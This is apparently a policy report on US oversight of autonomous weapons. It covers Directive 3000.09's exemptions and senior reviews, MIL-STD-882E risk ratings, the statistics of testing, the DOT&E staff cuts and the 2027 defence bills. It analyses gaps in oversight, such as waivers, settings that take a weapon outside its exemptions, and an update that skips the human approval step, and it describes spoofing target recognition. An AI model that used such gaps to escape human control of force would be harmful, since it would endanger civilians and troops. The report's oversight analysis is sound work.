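Autonomous weapons normally need a senior review, which is approval by three top officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones, when an attack comes too fast or in too great numbers for slower methods.
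- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against such objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example a microwave beam that stalls an engine.

None of the three exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people. An exempt weapon avoids only the senior review, and its developers still have to test it, provide for human judgment and obtain a legal review.

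Officials using the chart first check whether a weapon is covered by an earlier approval or is intended only for semi-autonomous use. If neither applies, they check the defensive and non-lethal exemptions. A weapon that fits none of these exemptions goes to senior review.

The first example is an interceptor that defends a base where soldiers live. Once a guard switches it on, it picks out incoming drones and attacks them, while the guard watches and can call it off. It is autonomous, but it fits the second exemption and needs no senior review. If the guard had to approve each target, as in the base example at the start of this report, the interceptor would be semi-autonomous and would leave the chart at the first question. The exemption would not apply if the Army sent the interceptor to hunt drones far beyond the base, because that is not local defence, or if its software also allowed attacks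 on the people launching the drones.

The second product is an uncrewed jet that flies beside a piloted fighter and fires only at targets an operator has selected. It is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review as long as it has no mode intended for autonomous attack. A function that shot down missiles aimed at the piloted fighter without waiting for permission would give the jet an autonomous mode, but the jet could still qualify for the second exemption if the operator could intervene in time. A function that let the jet search for air-defence radars and attack them by itself would require a senior review.

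A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, is the clearest case for senior review if it picks its own targets, because it is autonomous, lethal and used for attack rather than defense. But a company could sell the same airframe and recognition software for use with an operator who selects every target, and that version would be exempt. Under the directive, commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific approval. This safeguard works only if the commander knows that a setting has changed the weapon's category, and the directive doesn't require a technical lock on the setting.

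The fourth product is software that combines images and radio intercepts, ranks possible targets and passes the list to a staff officer. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so the chart's first question does not apply to software sold and used on its own. If the Army connected the software to launchers so that it could assign a target and fire, the combination could select and engage targets without an operator and would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. In an intermediate case, the software might send its choice straight to a gunner who approves it in a few seconds. The directive lists cuing targets to an operator as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, so officials could treat the software as part of the gun, but they could also treat it as a separate planning tool outside the directive.

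To close this gap, CSIS proposes that the definition cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. It argues that the definition is already based on the function of selecting and engaging targets, but that people still apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Under the proposal, the tests would apply to the software that chooses the target. CSIS also says the policy should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader and could include a program that only schedules ammunition deliveries. Just Security raises a related problem with AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders, since it is unclear where they fit among the existing categories.

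The armed services mostly make these classifications themselves. They submit the weapons that need approval, and they can ask a working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and other offices whether a particular system does. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require a written record whenever an office relies on an exemption, before development and again before fielding. Those records would show how officials classified a product such as the Altius, but the directive does not require officials to publish them.

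### What the reviewers must verify

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before fielding. The main difference between the two reviews' checklists is that the first covers designs and plans, while the second requires results.

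| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Limits of an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or seeks operator input | No separate item |
| Risk to bystanders | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
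| Failures and interference | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can read the system's status and switch functions on and off |
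| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The general testing rules still cover the time and area of an attack after the first review. But neither checklist contains a number. Testing has to meet a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended attack, and the reviewers decide what that standard is. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. For an interceptor, such a threshold might be a maximum rate of attacks on friendly aircraft.

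Human Rights Watch noted that the 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that systems were robust, whereas the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee that a weapon will never fail, but it also gives officials more room to accept thin evidence. The group was also concerned about the new definition of an unintended engagement, which used to cover damage to people or objects that operators had not meant to target and now covers the use of force against them. It feared that this left out harm such as that from a strike that wrecked a town's water supply. A Pentagon official said that the change was meant to broaden the term. The current definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow, which answers part of the objection.

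Formal development begins at an approval point called Milestone B in a major programme, and after a preliminary design review in other programmes. A company that develops a munition with its own money and offers it finished may have made its main design choices years before any official could review them. When the Pentagon will develop a weapon and then field it, the directive requires a review before each step, but it doesn't specify how the first review applies to a weapon that arrives complete. The buyer would have to obtain the company's design records and test data afterwards, under a contract that gives access to them.

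The second review is harder to avoid. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the office bought it, and explicitly includes prototypes. A munition bought under an other transaction agreement therefore needs the same approval for operational use as one bought under an ordinary contract. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

### Testing after software updates

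Approval applies to a particular version and use of a weapon. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, the weapon needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. The directive does not define how large a change must be to require new reviews. Retraining a model on clearer pictures of a tank the weapon already attacks would probably be minor. Adding trucks to the list of targets would be a much stronger case for a new review.

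Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon has passed its first operational test, its owners must collect data on it and check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides the details. Testers must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. They must also look for new "operating states", or distinct conditions the system can be in.

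A drone might have states for patrolling, tracking, waiting for approval, attacking and returning. Engineers record the permitted moves between them in a table called a state transition matrix. An update could keep all the same states but let the drone go directly from tracking to attacking, skipping the step at which a person approves the target. If the matrix changes, the testing director may order a new operational test of the whole system. A change to the matrix is a better trigger for retesting than the size of an update, because changing one line of code can remove an approval step.

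The directive requires updates to be quick as well as safe. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Companies that release software often, as Palantir and Anduril do, are well placed to meet this requirement, but each release adds to the testers' work. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

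### Waivers and the missing record of approvals

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. Human Rights Watch called the waiver a significant loophole, particularly because it is available even for weapons that attack people. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for the waiver. But the waiver lifts only the requirement for senior approval and the accompanying checklists. The separate rules on testing, human judgment and legal review remain in force, though the office that wants the weapon no longer has to persuade three senior officials from outside it that those rules have been met.

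Since December 2025, the annual defence act has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees when it issues a waiver. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* summarises the notice as a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Congress may have no record of waivers from before this requirement.

Even less is known about approvals. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly refused to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. One senior expert told the outlet in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one review had begun, though it doesn't show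 that any weapon passed.

No public record identifies a weapon from Anduril, Shield AI or anyone else that has received senior approval. Many products may be exempt, since most drones on sale leave target selection to an operator. Others may be at too early a stage, or their reviews may be secret. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply, so they can't tell whether the review is demanding or whether hardly any weapon has gone through it.

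The defence act for 2025 requires a full report to Congress's defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service wrote that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons.

### The revision Trump ordered

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which also dealt with suppliers' power over AI systems, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December the Pentagon had neither published nor announced a new version, so the 2023 text remained the latest public statement of the policy. Some changes may not be public. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, though on "sensitive national security issues" in general. A 2023 law requires the defense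 secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why, but it does not require him to tell anyone else.

The White House gave only broad instructions for the new directive's content. The directive must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers" but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

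The White House defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it. That could mean a guard stopping an interceptor in flight or an engineer reading the logs the next morning and sending out a correction. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter because the intervention has to come before unacceptable damage. If the revision replaced this older test with controllability, a weapon that no one could stop in time might still comply. Adding controllability while keeping the older test would usefully extend monitoring to AI that is not part of a weapon.

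Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians or allied troops, the host country could close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly to harden against deception. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

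Gallego had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week. The official who spoke to the outlet said that the forces comply with all laws and policies, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This reply establishes who is to blame after an accident but doesn't address Gallego's question about how much testing would be done beforehand. It is also hard to reconcile with the CSIS proposal, since commanders can hardly take responsibility for software whose reliability nobody was required to measure.

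Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version and has since left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the directive was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want weapons that work. That trust is partly justified, because commanders don't want a drone that attacks their own side. But they have less incentive to prevent rare failures, which may not show up in a quick trial, or harm to people outside the force. Horowitz himself thought Congress should pass a law to protect the human role in decisions to use force.

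### The bills in Congress

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defense bill that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add to it. Those rules would then bind the defense secretary until Congress amended them, whereas the Pentagon can change a directive on its own. The text largely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to keep authority over lethal force with humans, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

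According to Liang, the draft would require systems to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Systems would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. This record-keeping requirement would fill the largest gap in the directive's audit provisions. It would give investigators a legal basis for demanding the record of a wrong interception and buying offices a reason to require that record in the contract. The committee also wants a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal a fault that had appeared once at each of five bases.

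The draft would turn the existing senior review into law and specify criteria for testing. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and according to its summary, the bill would permit a new combatant command for them.

Critics found the draft incomplete. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS pointed out that it does not specify what that judgment would involve. The list of required controls narrows the meaning somewhat, because a weapon with no means of intervention would fail under any definition of "appropriate". *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also identified important gaps in the protection of civilians.

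The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the details to officials. If that version prevailed, Congress would be requiring a revision that the president had also ordered on 5 June, and the Pentagon would keep the power to undo it.

Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, recorded that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's remained a committee draft. On 8 December the House committee released a final text of 4,110 pages. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, but that the two chambers seemed to be planning different ways to pass it. The Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with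 other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has several narrower sections that bear on these purchases. Their headings include standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and an alternative testing route for selected programmes. The counter-drone standards could affect Anduril directly, since Lattice is the Army's common platform for such weapons. Neither chamber had passed the final text when the committee released it, so the Senate committee's rules on manual control, targeting records and incident reports did not yet bind the Pentagon.

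## The military safety standard and the Pentagon's test offices

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but sets no numerical threshold for it. It refers developers to Military Standard 882E, a general Pentagon procedure for finding and ranking the dangers of any kind of equipment. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how bad and how likely each accident would be, and reduce the risk as far as they can. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

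The main military safety standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the online defence purchasing guide AcqNotes, dates the current version to September 2023 and notes that safety assessments must cover hazards from autonomy and AI. Slides from a conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, report that by 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and the Air Force was preparing to write a successor, 882F, if the other services agreed. No successor seems to have come into force since, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

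### Severity, probability and accepted risk

The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. An interceptor that brought down a medical helicopter would count. Engineers place each possible mishap in one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm, or a loss of at least $10 million.
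- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental harm, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental harm, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

The top severity category starts at a single death, so an accident that kills one soldier ranks the same as one that kills 100. Engineers then combine severity with probability to get a risk level.

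| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

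A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that a design change has removed. The figures are examples, and each programme chooses whether to count accidents per flight hour, per missile fired or per vehicle lifetime. That choice can change a hazard's level. If a drone wrongly attacks once in 2,000 flight hours, the hazard is "remote" when measured per flight hour. But if the drone makes only one attack every 100 hours, one in 20 of its attacks is wrong, and the hazard is "probable" when measured per attack.

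No risk level automatically stops a programme. Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, an official of the right rank must accept the risk. A representative of the users must also formally agree if the risk is High or Serious.

The standard also ranks the remedies for hazards. Engineers should first try to remove a hazard by design, then to make it less likely or less severe, then to add a protective device, then a warning. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. This ranking matters for override. If a supplier's only protection against shooting down a helicopter is telling the guard to look carefully, it is using the weakest remedy. A device that blocks launches towards the base's landing path would rank higher.

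A company has to follow the standard only if its contract cites it. Even then, only the definitions and general requirements apply unless the contract names further tasks, such as a safety review of each engineering change or a hazard analysis of several connected systems. The hazard analysis would suit Lattice, which links many makers' sensors and weapons. The general requirements help with audits because they give the government access to the hazard log and broad rights in the data behind it. Outsiders can't tell whether any order under the Army's Anduril and Palantir contracts cites the standard.

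### How software changes the method

Engineers can use records of similar bolts to estimate how often a bolt will break. Software has no such records because most programs are specific to one use, and the standard states that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". A Pentagon handbook on software safety, quoted in another NDIA presentation, tells engineers to assume that a program will fail unless some analysis supports a lower probability.

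The standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control that software has over dangerous hardware. It sets out five software control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and nobody can detect a fault and step in before the mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or it shows an operator a warning that demands immediate action.
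3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a person or another system must complete, and independent backups cover each hazard.
4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting.
5. No safety impact.

The standard defines these names differently from the directive. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, while the standard defines software as autonomous if no one can step in. An interceptor that picks its own targets while a guard has time to stop it is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its launch software could be semi-autonomous under the standard. A contract that uses either word should state which document's definition applies.

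Category and severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of checking.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

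At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it doesn't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 it doesn't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no analysis or tests.

Software that can release a missile from a drone is rated catastrophic in severity because a wrong release could kill someone. If it can fire with no chance for anyone to intervene, it falls in category 1 and gets index 1, which requires every kind of analysis. If an operator must press a button before the missile leaves, the software can move to category 3 and index 2. The programme then no longer has to analyse the code, but it still has to do everything else that index 1 requires.

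The button justifies even this small reduction only if the rest of the system meets the assumptions of category 3, which are that faults will be detected and that the operator has more than one source of information. If the operator sees only the targeting software's label, an ambulance that the software mistook for a tank will look like a tank on the screen too. A design that fires by default unless the operator stops it in time is category 2 at best. For a catastrophic mishap, it gets index 1, the same as software with no operator. The difference makes sense because a distracted operator or a dead radio link prevents a shot in the first design but permits it in the second.

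A programme can skip the required work, but it has to leave a record. If the analysis for index 1 is missing or incomplete, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then document whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk. An investigator could later use that record to find out who made the decision.

Code analysis is less useful for systems that learn. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, explains that such systems take their logic from patterns in training data, whereas programmers write a conventional system's rules by hand. A reviewer could read all of a target recogniser's code without finding out why it mistakes a bird for a drone, so more of the evidence has to come from tests.

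### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose an interceptor makes a dangerous mistake in some fraction *p* of its trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen only clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became implausible. Taking a 5 per cent chance as the limit gives (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and so:

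*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 9.5 per cent, so the results can't rule out a failure in nearly one use in ten. For the four targets that Anduril said its system shot down at Yuma in 2025, the same bound on the miss rate is about 53 per cent.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. Showing that it is below one in a million, the standard's "improbable" level, takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial used up a $100,000 interceptor, the 2,995 trials would cost about $300 million.

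Some trials are much cheaper. A company can run target-recognition software on thousands of recorded or simulated scenes overnight without launching anything. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the scenes resemble real use, and the test doesn't cover the radio, the launcher or the guard.

The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that trials don't affect one another, and that they resemble the conditions of use. Learning systems fit these assumptions poorly. Retraining produces a different model, so strictly the count of trials starts again, and the manual warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Mistakes also cluster. A model that misidentifies a helicopter in fog will probably do so in frame after frame, so 3,000 images from one foggy flight are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. If an army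 fields 500 copies of the model, all of them share the weakness.

An enemy who adapts makes the failure estimate even less reliable, because the enemy chooses the conditions. An interceptor might misjudge one object in 10,000 in ordinary traffic. If an attacker discovers that a strip of reflective tape makes a drone look like a bird, every attacking drone will soon carry the tape, and the failure rate for those drones could approach 100 per cent. The earlier trials were accurate only for conditions in which nobody was trying to cause the failure. Testers can hire people to attack the system before it is fielded, but they can't estimate how often an enemy will think of something they missed.

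### The company, the service and the Director

The company that builds a system tests it first. It has the most data and the quickest access to engineers who can correct faults, but it also has a product to sell. The military service's programme office oversees developmental testing, which looks for faults in the design. In 2025 the Pentagon published two guidebooks for this stage, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. Its developmental test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging.

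In operational testing, the next stage, each service's test agency, which is separate from the programme office, gives the system to ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots in realistic conditions. The results can differ sharply from the engineers' figures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of an AI module may not match its performance in operations. It also recommended adapting test safety rules for uncrewed vehicles, because a failed trial puts fewer lives at risk. This could allow more trials.

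The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the military services' testing of new systems. Congress created the post in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, which makes the office harder for a service to overrule. Its staff approve test plans for systems on an oversight list, judge whether the testing was adequate and write an independent assessment, but they mostly don't run the trials themselves. A system gets on the list because of its cost, its importance in combat, or strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon.

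The Director's office (DOT&E) approved 87 test plans in the year to September 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It rejected one plan and one broader test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations. Of 26 evaluations, it found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Causes of the shortfalls included fielding a system before any operational test and testing a version that differed from the one in the field.

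The office could judge the effectiveness of only 11 systems, and it found four effective, three ineffective and four partly effective. In ten reports it lacked the data for a full assessment. These systems are few and varied, from missiles to medical records, so the proportions are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. The report has no chapter on Lattice, Hivemind or Maven, although some of that software may be part of systems it covers.

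### What the testing manual demands

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies across the Pentagon's purchasing routes, including the fast ones. Its most useful requirement concerns who sees the test data.

Developers use one set of data to train a model and a second to tune it. They share a third set with the testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The manual adds a fourth, independent set, which testers must keep from the developers. Because the developers haven't seen this set, they can't tune the model to it. It shares no items with the other three, and it must include faulty inputs and conditions unlike those in training. The manual suggests, but does not require, that testers enlarge the independent set over time, which would help because a company may learn what is in it from repeated results.

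Test plans must include measures of accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy alone can mislead when threats are rare. Suppose a base's sensors pick up 1,000 objects, of which ten are hostile drones and 990 are birds. The software raises 20 alarms, nine for drones and 11 for birds. It has classified 988 objects correctly, so its accuracy is 98.8 per cent. Its recall, the share of real drones it caught, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, is only 45 per cent, so a guard who approved every alarm would fire at 11 birds as well as the nine drones.

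Under the manual, testers must also measure how quickly the system responds and assess whether users can predict what it will do, understand its decisions, and notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. These measures could show whether an override works in practice. For example, a working stop button would be of little use if operators needed 20 seconds to notice a problem with an interceptor that reaches its target in ten.

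The manual also requires testers to try to deceive the system and corrupt its training data. Programme managers must set criteria for new tests after fielding, which gives offices a way to apply the directive's retesting rule. Testers must make it possible to detect drift, the gradual change in a system's surroundings that makes its training outdated. They must also support the monitoring of fielded systems. The manual gives automatic disengagement and a way to return to an earlier version as examples of this, but doesn't require every system to have them.

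Nearly all of this depends on access. The manual requires the programme manager to give the test team the developer's data and trained models, along with the rights to use them. Testers are to advise on contracts that would give access to the company's computing environment, training methods and safety documents. Commercial software licences rarely grant this much access, so the government should negotiate it with Anduril or Palantir before signing, while the company still wants the order.

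The manual sets no pass mark, so an office could measure precision as instructed and accept 45 per cent. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, until test methods for them mature. The exclusion covers the large language models that Palantir connects to its products, and would cover software trained by reinforcement learning to fly a drone. The exclusion was cautious in 2024, but the Pentagon's most detailed rules for testing AI now don't apply to some of the AI it most wants to buy.

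### The 2025 cut to the Director's staff

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. An official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised posts, which can include vacancies, and its breakdown by unit adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

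Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democrats on the armed services committees, give a higher starting figure. They cite GAO's briefing slides for a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, the same low point as in the other counts.

Hegseth's memo gave duplication and cost as the reasons for the cut. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He put the savings at more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. But unnamed sources in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said that the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's missile shield, had at least partly triggered the cut.

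Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the savings "false efficiencies" in the committee Democrats' *Smith Statement in Response to Hegseth Gutting DOT&E*. Warren and Norcross complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cut. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cut and say who had calculated the savings.

GAO's findings are stronger evidence than either side's statements, because its auditors interviewed the people doing the work. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Hegseth had also ended contractor support, and a stoppage on one contract disrupted access to test data for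 about two months. The evidence of the cut's effects is still mostly testimony. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault as a result, though such a fault might take years to appear.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. It also reported that the office had dropped others after deciding they no longer needed oversight.

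For newer suppliers, the programmes that never get on the list may matter more. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to the GAO slides that Warren and Norcross cite. Staff feared that the services would use the route to avoid operational testing. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such programmes, since the law now leaves room to omit them.

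The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. In August 2026 Warren and Norcross argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

### Contractor data and the public record

In the annual report, acting Director Carroll Quade set out a plan to use data from a programme's whole life, including the contractor's own tests. He wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers would join a programme earlier, when faults are cheaper to correct, and companies would build diagnostic tools into their software.

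There is a good statistical argument for using contractors' test data. No service will pay for 2,995 live trials of every interceptor, but a company may have run that many during development, and ignoring them would waste evidence. The idea also predates the staff cut, since testers already had instructions in Manual 5000.101 to make the most of contractor data. The old arrangement had weaknesses too. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon test policies often failed to involve testers early, and it made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to Warren and Norcross.

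But the company chooses where to test, when to stop and which runs to call invalid. If Anduril supplied 3,000 clean trials of Lattice, the Director's staff would have to check that they all used the version now for sale, that the conditions resembled a real base, and that no failed run was missing. The annual report lists the lack of operational context in developmental tests as a limitation. Checking a company's data takes people who know the technology, and the office now has fewer of them. Quade plans to study which skills the Pentagon's testers lost in the recent cuts. Until then, the independent data set that the manual requires is the best protection, because it gives testers at least one result that the company couldn't prepare for.

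By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all the Director's annual reports, the public's easiest way to follow the office's work, from the office's website. The reports were all unclassified. The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO, a watchdog group. On 17 August POGO found that the files were still online without links, and it published its own copies.

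Warren and Norcross argue that the removal defies the law. The passage they quote requires the Director to give Congress a version free of secrecy controls, but it doesn't mention a website. Their stronger point is that the office has published such reports for about 40 years, and that publicity pressures programmes to correct their faults. They gave Hegseth until 26 August to explain. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported at the end of that month that congressional leaders were still demanding answers.

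## The Air Force's drone wingmen

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme buys uncrewed jets to fly beside the US Air Force's piloted fighters. These wingmen will carry extra missiles and extend the range of the fighters' sensors, and the Air Force wants the first ones mainly for air-to-air combat. Anduril builds one of the two designs, and its Lattice software is competing with Shield AI's Hivemind to direct both aircraft. The Pentagon's testing rules are hard to apply to the programme because the Air Force ordered production less than eight months after Anduril's jet first flew.

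### From prototypes to production

In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, which built the Predator drone, to design, build and test prototype drone wingmen. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, the losing companies stayed in a pool of more than 20 that could compete for later work, including production. In July the service picked five firms to write the mission software. Albon (2024) reported in *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* that the service planned at the time to field at least 1,000 wingmen by the late 2030s.

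General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury, followed in October, after engine damage in ground testing. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril emphasised the "semiautonomous" piloting of that flight. The word here refers to flying, whereas in Directive 3000.09 it refers to choosing targets, so an aircraft that flies semi-autonomously could still carry an autonomous weapon.

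On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production, four months ahead of schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 combat-ready wingmen by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all. The production versions are called the FQ-42 and FQ-44, without the Y that marks a prototype.

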